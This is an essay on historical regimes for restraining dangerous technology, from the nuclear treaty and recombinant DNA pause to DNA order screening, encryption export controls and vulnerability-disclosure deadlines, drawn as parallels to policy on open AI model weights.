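In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). More than thirty states have explored getting nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

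The treaty does not explain the whole difference. Forecasters in the 1960s largely counted the countries that would be able to build a bomb, and many of those never wanted one. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban at the time, so he had reason to stress the danger.

Any comparison of members with non-members has the same difficulty. Countries with no interest in the bomb lose little by signing, so members would build fewer bombs even if the treaty did nothing. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) tries to correct for this. It uses states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments in general, and adjusts the comparison for that willingness. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Fuhrmann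 and Lupu suggest that the treaty makes cheating riskier because governments know more about one another, and that domestic politics help to hold a government to its word.

This is decent evidence that the treaty had some effect, but a government's general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to its private views on nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has joined, which leaves few non-members for comparison, and only a few countries ever seriously tried to build the bomb. Another CSIS article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, examines whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect and reports that 13 quantitative studies reached differing conclusions.

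Coe and Vaynman (2015) use game theory to argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to be both a grand bargain that most countries accepted willingly and a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Scholars had tended to see it as one or the other. Most countries would rather live without the bomb if their rivals do too, but a few want it regardless, and if they get it, their neighbours will reconsider. The superpowers therefore had to coerce those few. This took a lot of resources, and they could manage it only because most countries complied voluntarily. They also had to act together, because the United States would be worse off if it restrained its allies while the Soviet Union armed its own.

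Coe and Vaynman support the model with records of the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. In their account, the superpowers began to cooperate after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became much more difficult allies. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation in a collection of reviews (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the two powers reached agreement because each could by then destroy the other. If Nuti is right, rivals will agree to restrain third parties only once neither expects to gain much by racing ahead.

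American security guarantees also persuaded some capable countries not to build nuclear weapons. In the 1970s South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after Washington put pressure on it, including over the alliance itself. Hal Brands points out in the same reviews that a guarantee is hard to separate from the troops that back it up. Sanctions have worked less consistently, partly because governments suspend them when they have more important goals. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would set the matter aside for now.

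Coe and Vaynman's account, which combines consent and coercion, fits this history best, although nobody can say how much each contributed. Because of the norm, few countries needed coercing, and coercing those few reassured the others that they would not be left behind.

### Khan's network and North Korea

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that did research for a European enrichment consortium. He took home centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts, and used both to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network evaded the supplier groups' controls by ordering parts from many firms and having others made in countries with weak export controls, including at a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts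 to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its programme and handed over materials that included drawings of a nuclear bomb.

Libya got little use from the drawings alone and never ran a working enrichment plant, even with a supplier as capable as Khan. He confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. That April, the Security Council required all states to adopt export controls and to outlaw help for non-state groups seeking nuclear weapons.

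North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal, and froze its reactor under a deal with the United States in 1994. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty the following January. It tested a bomb in October 2006 and has been under UN sanctions since.

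Material accounting thus detected the breach more than a decade before the test, but other governments were unable or unwilling to stop it. No other country has left the treaty. According to CSIS, none has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

### The treaty in 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, as did the 2015 and 2022 conferences. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under inspection. The conference's president,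 Do Hung Viet, never put the text to a decision and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

The disagreements went well beyond Iran. The five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, and China refused to join talks on limiting arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

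The treaty's legal obligations do not depend on a final document, and the next conference will meet in 2031. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the repeated deadlocks on single regional disputes, which he thinks such conferences should not focus on. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry between the great powers is eroding the cooperation the regime depended on. If Coe and Vaynman are right, this erosion is a worse sign than a failed conference, because countries that have given up the bomb need to believe that someone will restrain the rest.

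### Uranium and model weights

Material accounting can detect the removal of plutonium because less of it remains in the store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so an audit of a developer's files would not show that anything was missing. The nearest equivalent to fissile material is the advanced chips used for training, which are scarce and made by few companies. A later section discusses proposals to control them. But chips mainly limit who can train new models, and they matter less once an existing model's weights are online.

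CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) used three historical cases to study when great powers cooperate on nuclear matters. It found cooperation more likely when they don't worry about which of them gains more, when their leaders think long-term, and when cheating is hard to hide. Violations of a ban on publishing model weights would be hard to hide, because publication is public. But great powers would worry about which of them gains more from AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from further nuclear weapons once it can be sure of retaliating against an attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. They also point out that private companies are developing AI for use throughout the economy, while governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

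The closest parallel in the treaty to a norm against releasing weights is Article I, under which the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. They gave up little by promising this, since a country that has the bomb rarely wants others to have it. An open-weight developer attracts users and influence by giving its models away, so it would need a reason to stop. States outside the treaty have also spread the bomb slowly, if at all. India has not given its bombs to other countries, and Pakistan's A. Q. Khan could supply only a few customers, slowly and with parts that governments could seize. North Korea needed more than three years after leaving the treaty to test a bomb, whereas a developer that abandoned a norm on weights could publish a finished model the same day.

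## Moratoria, withheld papers and DNA order screening in biology

Inspectors have much less to measure in biology than in nuclear work. They can weigh plutonium, but microbes multiply from samples too small to weigh, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. In this respect, a virus is more like a file of model weights than like uranium. Biologists and governments have tried to restrict dangerous work before experiments begin, before papers are published, when materials are sold and, most recently, when AI models are trained.

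### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs it with the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, held a month earlier. The convention forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but has no inspection regime. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

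The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place within Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

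Members later negotiated for years over an inspection protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. Suspicions have continued. In 2021 American intelligence publicly asserted for the first time that North Korea, also a member, had produced biological weapons agents (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

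The Soviet government broke the norm, but its lies suggest that it recognised the norm, since a government that saw nothing wrong with such weapons would have had less to hide. The convention is more like a promise that outsiders cannot check, such as a developer's promise to test a model thoroughly before release, than like a ban on publishing weights.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford was working with DNA from a monkey tumour virus and from a virus that infects bacteria. He lectured on this work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes him recalling that some eighty people argued about the hazards until midnight. The worry was that bacteria carrying tumour genes might escape the laboratory and get into people. Berg postponed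 the experiment that would have made such bacteria.

In July 1974 he and several colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they asked researchers everywhere to stop giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and to stop joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. They asked only for caution in joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen also signed, although they had developed the leading technique and stood to lose many experiments.

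The pause was to last until an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants replaced the pause with two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. They also defined four levels of physical containment so that most of the work could resume with safeguards.

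In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines. Laboratories that wanted NIH money had to follow them, and their institutions had to set up biosafety committees. NIH later enforced the guidelines by taking grants away from Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many followed them anyway. NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s because the feared organisms had not appeared.

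The pause was easier to keep than Szilard's plan for fission for several reasons. The people who asked for it were giving up their own experiments, and any molecular biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was on the short list of those to be paused. All the laboratories waited together for about seven months, so none fell behind the others, an assurance Joliot had found missing in 1939. A funder that could withhold money then took over enforcement while the laboratories were still willing to cooperate.

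It was also a fairly easy case. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the participants did not have to address deliberate misuse, which is the main concern with published model weights. Because the hazards turned out to be small, nobody can say whether the pause prevented any harm.

### The bird flu papers

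In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the groups' papers without the details needed to repeat the work.

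The board could only ask the journals to withhold details. The journals delayed the papers, but their editors wanted public health researchers with good reason to be able to see the full versions, and officials never found a workable way to arrange this. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they eventually extended to a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

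On 29 and 30 March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously backed Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to back the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board still saw some potential for misuse, but new information from the authors had "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. For instance, Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Kawaoka told the board that viruses already circulating needed very few further mutations. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he attributed the reversal to a better understanding of the work's implications for public health.

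Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained in a letter that the agenda had not allowed a balanced reconsideration. CTV News reported his warning that the board had merely "kicked the can down the road" towards another confrontation with Fouchier. His complaint has some force, because the board relied heavily on new data from the researchers, who had the most to gain from publication.

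The Dutch government meanwhile treated the paper as an export. European law requires a licence to send certain sensitive technology abroad, and officials decided that Fouchier's methods fell under this rule. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied under protest and received one in April. *Science* printed the paper in June. His medical centre still challenged the licence requirement in court, and in 2013 a Dutch court agreed with the government that the exemption for basic research did not apply. An appeals court set aside that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left open whether a European state may require a licence to publish a scientific paper.

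Berg's group had asked for restraint before anyone did the experiments. In 2011, by contrast, the viruses already existed, Fouchier had described them at a conference in September, and reviewers had copies of the manuscripts. The board also had no agreed rule about which flu results were too dangerous to publish, so its members had to argue over the two papers while the authors waited. A company deciding whether to publish a finished model is in much the same position as Fouchier, because it has already paid for the work and expects to benefit from publishing it.

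### From editing papers to refusing money

American officials gradually shifted their controls from publication to funding. The day before the board's reversal, the government had told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. From 2014 to 2017 it stopped paying for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and afterwards it judged such proposals case by case. Suspicion that Covid-19 came from a laboratory added to the pressure for stricter controls.

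In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to halt funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new and harmful abilities. The full policy followed on 28 July 2026 and prohibits federally funded work in seven categories. Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the policy, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that these include experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American government had once wanted to edit the two scientists' results.

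Researchers who break new US rules on high-risk pathogen research can lose their grants and become ineligible for new federal life-science money for up to five years, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). An independent board will review doubtful projects, which the agencies funding them used to do. The policy seems to apply to every pathogen, while earlier rules relied on lists.

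The drawback is that the line between restricted and permitted research is vaguer. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) describes scientists who favour tighter regulation but fear that the wording will cause confusion. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax as well as too strict. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remain suspended. The policy does not cover privately funded research, and Congress would have to pass a law to change that.

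### Screening DNA orders

Researchers can type a gene's sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists in New York built poliovirus from DNA ordered this way, without starting from live virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address.

A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. An expert reviews any match, and the supplier asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how this became the industry's standard. In 2009 a group of German firms was finishing a code of conduct that required experts to review matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper scheme in which software would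 check orders against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences, without human review. Critics objected that it was weaker than what many firms already did, and by September the two companies had withdrawn it.

In November both companies joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol did require human review. The two market leaders gave up a cheaper method after others in the field objected, which is better evidence of a norm than the protocol itself. The firms also had an interest in appearing respectable. An earlier industry group had openly wanted to shape regulation before an accident or attack led to clumsier rules.

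The consortium's founders had about 80 per cent of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, uses the same share for the later, larger consortium and infers that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. This estimate is rough, because some firms outside the consortium also screen and the consortium's share of sales may differ from its share of orders. New members of the consortium have to show that they can screen, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) found that nobody retests them afterwards.

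Screening also takes a growing share of a supplier's costs, because the price of DNA has fallen steadily while the price of an expert's time has not. Free software helps, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several tools, but someone still has to investigate the matches. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, and that a competitor who skips it may get the sale. This is why many suppliers have asked governments to make screening compulsory. A firm that already screens would lose little from such a law, and its cheaper rivals would have to pay for screening too.

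### The rules on screening in 2026

The American government issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. According to a report that Epstein and colleagues cite, most suppliers were following it by 2015, and federally funded researchers bought much of the DNA. If the government required those researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, suppliers would have to screen to keep their business. President Biden's administration adopted that idea in 2024, to take effect in April 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it and in May 2025 asked for a replacement within 90 days. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

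NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new system. Researchers with federal life-science grants may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will test the screening tools, where the 2024 rules had relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Other governments have gone less far, or are still deciding:

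| Where | Measure | Who has to comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal screening policy | Federally funded life-science buyers, and suppliers that want their orders | In full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Gene synthesis suppliers | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
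| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled |
| China | No national rule | Large firms such as BGI screen as consortium members | No rule proposed |

The American policy could reach well beyond the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make up 30 to 40 per cent of the world market, and that compulsory screening for that market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The second estimate assumes that foreign suppliers would screen everyone once they had a system for Americans. NTI points out that the current policy does not require suppliers to screen their private customers, and that firms with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates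 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

Scientists have found other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about buyers who split an order among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new benchtop synthesizers, the machines that make DNA inside a customer's laboratory. Machines already in use are out of reach, much as downloaded model weights are. NIST also has no guarantee of the money it needs for the work.

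In June 2026 the heads of leading AI companies joined biologists and former officials in an open letter, reported by GEN (2026), that asked Congress to make screening of DNA orders compulsory. They had good reason to ask, because an AI-designed sequence is harmless until someone makes the DNA, but another industry would also be the one to pay for the screening. The same method would be hard to apply to model weights. DNA suppliers screen because they want to keep selling to researchers with grants, whereas a developer that gives its weights away has no sale to lose when someone downloads them.

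### Genome models without viral data

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed a set of community commitments. They promised to evaluate the risks of their systems and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, which made the suppliers the main point of control. They did not promise to withhold any model, so the custom of open publication stayed in place. They also created no body to check whether signatories kept their word.

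The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, trained Evo 2 on DNA from across all forms of life and published the model's weights, code and training data in 2025. Before training, the institute and its partners removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The precaution made sense, because later that year researchers used related models to design new bacteriophages that worked in the laboratory.

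As expected, Evo 2 performed poorly on the viruses left out of its training data. Leaving genomes out also prevents a model from leaking them. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests for such leaks by checking whether outsiders can get a model to reproduce its training sequences.

Exclusion holds less well once the weights are public. Black and colleagues retrained an open genome model on viral data and found that this restored part of the missing ability. Viral genomes are available in public databases, so the developers had removed something that a capable user could put back. The retraining still takes skill and computing power, and a partial recovery is a long way from a working weapon. But exclusion is a delay and a filter against casual misuse, and a norm that treated it as a full safeguard would allow some releases that it ought to stop. (Safeguards in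 general-purpose models raise similar problems.)

The Arc Institute gave up little by excluding the data. It could still publish openly, and most users did not need the missing viruses. The exclusion mainly hindered researchers studying human and animal viruses. Even so, most developers of biological models have not adopted any comparable safeguard.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but all known organisms use the same form of each kind, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the natural predators of bacteria could not digest it, so it might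 spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

A group of scientists asked researchers not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They exempted individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, as Berg had been working with tumour viruses. They thought the ability to create mirror organisms was at least ten years away.

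The warning has already influenced policy. A footnote in the American rules of July 2026 adds mirror organisms to the work that federal money may not support. No government has banned them by law, and some scientists think a ban would be premature. The norm has been easy to follow so far because no company sells mirror bacteria, no laboratory has a finished one to publish, and the line between a mirror molecule and a living mirror cell is fairly clear. Its first serious test will come when someone is close to making a mirror bacterium. AI developers could also try to agree on a threshold before any of them has trained a model that crosses it, but they have much less time, and several are already competing to build more capable models.

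## Encryption exports, intrusion software and vulnerability disclosure

Software is as easy to copy as model weights, so attempts to control dangerous software are a closer parallel to restricting open release than anything in nuclear policy or biology. The American government tried for years to stop the export of strong encryption software, and largely gave up in 2000. Security researchers have had more success with their own rule, which only delays the publication of vulnerabilities.

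### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the main users were governments and armies, and American law put encryption on the same export list as weapons. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. By the 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted encryption too.

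The controls led Netscape to make an American version of its web browser with 128-bit keys and an international version with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days using idle computers. The American version was hard enough to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the weaker international one.

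Individuals were harder to control. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's human-readable source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully send abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it into working software.

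Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the code, instructions in English and his academic paper. They dropped the claim about the paper after he sued. In 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled that the First Amendment protected source code as speech. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own licensing rules. In August 1997 Patel found those rules unconstitutional too. She suspended her order during the government's appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

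In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld the district judge's ruling by two votes to one (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999). The court objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, without any more specific standard. The President had no deadline for answering applications referred to him, and no court could review a final refusal.

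The court withdrew this opinion in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the panel could do so, the government announced that it would change the rules. In January 2000 it exempted publicly available encryption source code from licensing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein largely got what he wanted, but the Ninth Circuit never settled the constitutional question.

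### Why published code is hard to control

Under the Commerce Department's rules, people could export printed encryption code without a licence, but they needed one to export the same code on a floppy disk. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that someone could easily scan into a computer. They also counted posting code on the internet as exporting it, unless the person posting it took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it.

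American export law generally exempts software that is already available to the public, since there is little point in licensing the export of something foreigners can download. Until 2000, the government denied this exemption to encryption. The exemption has an odd effect when the worry is publication itself, because a company that sells a program to one foreign customer may need a licence, while someone who gives it to the whole world does not. The Commerce Department accepted the same result in January 2025, when it issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but not on published weights. The next administration abandoned the rule in May.

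Developers of open-weight models could not rely on every part of Bernstein's argument. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reports that Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and called Bernstein's code "text intended for human understanding". Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, but the court's objection to giving officials unlimited discretion would still apply to a badly written licensing rule.

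The encryption export controls had legal force but no norm behind them. The agencies asking for restraint wanted to read other people's messages, and many cryptographers thought that publishing good encryption was the responsible thing to do. American companies lost foreign customers by complying and got nothing in return. In 2015, long after the policy ended, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

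### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

The next attempt was meant to protect activists and dissidents from government surveillance, according to Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*. In 2011 Egyptian protesters found documents in a state security building offering their government FinFisher, a European spyware product. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, added such tools to its lists.

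Just Security reported that the text defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". The software also had to extract or alter data, or make a program run instructions from outside. States agreed to license the systems that deliver and command such software, and the technology for developing it.

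The definition also described much of what honest security researchers do. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to get past a computer's defences. Just Security doubted that governments could write rules covering FinFisher without also covering information about vulnerabilities, or even self-updating programs.

Some countries applied the new controls immediately, and the European Union adopted the wording almost verbatim, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). The United States had to write its own rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in May 2015. The proposal received what Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* calls a deluge of comments. An American who found a flaw in a foreign company's product would have needed a licence to tell the company, SC Media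 reported, and might have needed another to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Researchers often send reports to a shared address without knowing who will read them, as SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* pointed out, so they could not have identified the recipient.

The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 the American government decided to renegotiate the international text. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the government won exceptions for research in December 2017. The changes protected people who share information to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. A participant in the negotiations, writing in The Hill, called the progress "substantial and important". The United States did not put its version of the controls into force until 2022.

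The Wassenaar rules did less to protect dissidents, because a licensing system only restrains sales that officials want to stop. Italy allowed the spyware company Hacking Team to export widely until 2016. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus, which some governments used against journalists.

The drafters defined dangerous tools by their technique, which both attackers and defenders use. A capability threshold for hacking could have the same problem, because a model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who fix them.

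### How vulnerability disclosure works

Security researchers have a process for handling dangerous information, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to users, and the details then become public. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, published by CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the aim as reducing attackers' advantage while the vendor deals with the problem. A coordinator like CERT/CC can step in if a flaw affects many vendors or the vendor does not reply.

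A vendor who controls when a flaw is disclosed has little reason to fix it quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a disclosure deadline because its researchers had let vendors control the timing for over a decade, with poor results. Many fixes had taken more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019), while attackers were finding some of the same flaws. Publishing every flaw immediately would have put pressure on vendors, but it would also have put their users at risk.

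Google chose its 90-day disclosure deadline without a precise calculation. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws, 120. Google (2015) called its choice "middle-of-the-road" and invited other researchers to copy the policy word for word. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported that the Zero Day Initiative had shortened its deadline from 180 days after nine years of data showed vendors adapting to deadlines.

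From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero also gave users time to install a patch before it published the details of a flaw. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47 and the team publishes the details 30 days later, on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published that day, although it might grant an extension to a vendor who could promise a fix within two more weeks.

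Vendors nearly always met the deadline. By July 2025 Google's Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. It had made exceptions in ten cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that took 216 days. These are Google's own figures, and Project Zero mostly examines products from companies with large security teams, so other vendors may do worse. But over seven years the team had seen one vendor become 40 per cent faster at responding to flaws in the same product.

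Microsoft disliked Google Project Zero's disclosure policy at first. Its head of security response, Chris Betz, said in 2015 that publishing exploit details increased the potential for attacks on millions of customers, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. Project Zero answers that it usually publishes only one part of what an attacker would need, and that anyone able to supply the rest could probably find other flaws anyway.

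Both sides have reasons to keep to the arrangement. The vendor gets a private warning and time to prepare a fix, which spares it the embarrassment of a public flaw with no patch. The finder gets a safer product and knows they will eventually be able to publish and receive credit. Gregory Breit's committee made physicists much the same promise of eventual publication and credit in 1940. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder can easily penalize it by publishing the flaw. Google applies the deadline to its own products too, which makes it harder for competitors to dismiss the policy as a weapon against them.

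The fixed deadline was never universal. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default, to give maintainers more time for complex flaws. Intelligence agencies and the brokers who supply them often keep flaws secret so they can exploit them.

### AI and the 90-day deadline

A 90-day wait makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, but AI has made it much more likely that someone will. In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a public patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Another researcher agreed a five-day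 embargo with Linux distributors that spring, but within hours others who had found the same kind of flaw published it. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a 15-fold increase in duplicate bug reports since 2023.

Project Zero had hoped to shorten its deadlines gradually. Willis (2021), a member of the team, expected to move to 84 days plus 28 in 2022, but the 90-day rule stayed. On 13 November 2026 the team announced a much steeper cut. Anthropic announced its own cut three days later.

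| | Project Zero's old rule | Project Zero's new rule | Anthropic's new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a flaw | 90 days | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| Wait after a patch | 30 days | None; details appear at the deadline | Generally 30 days |
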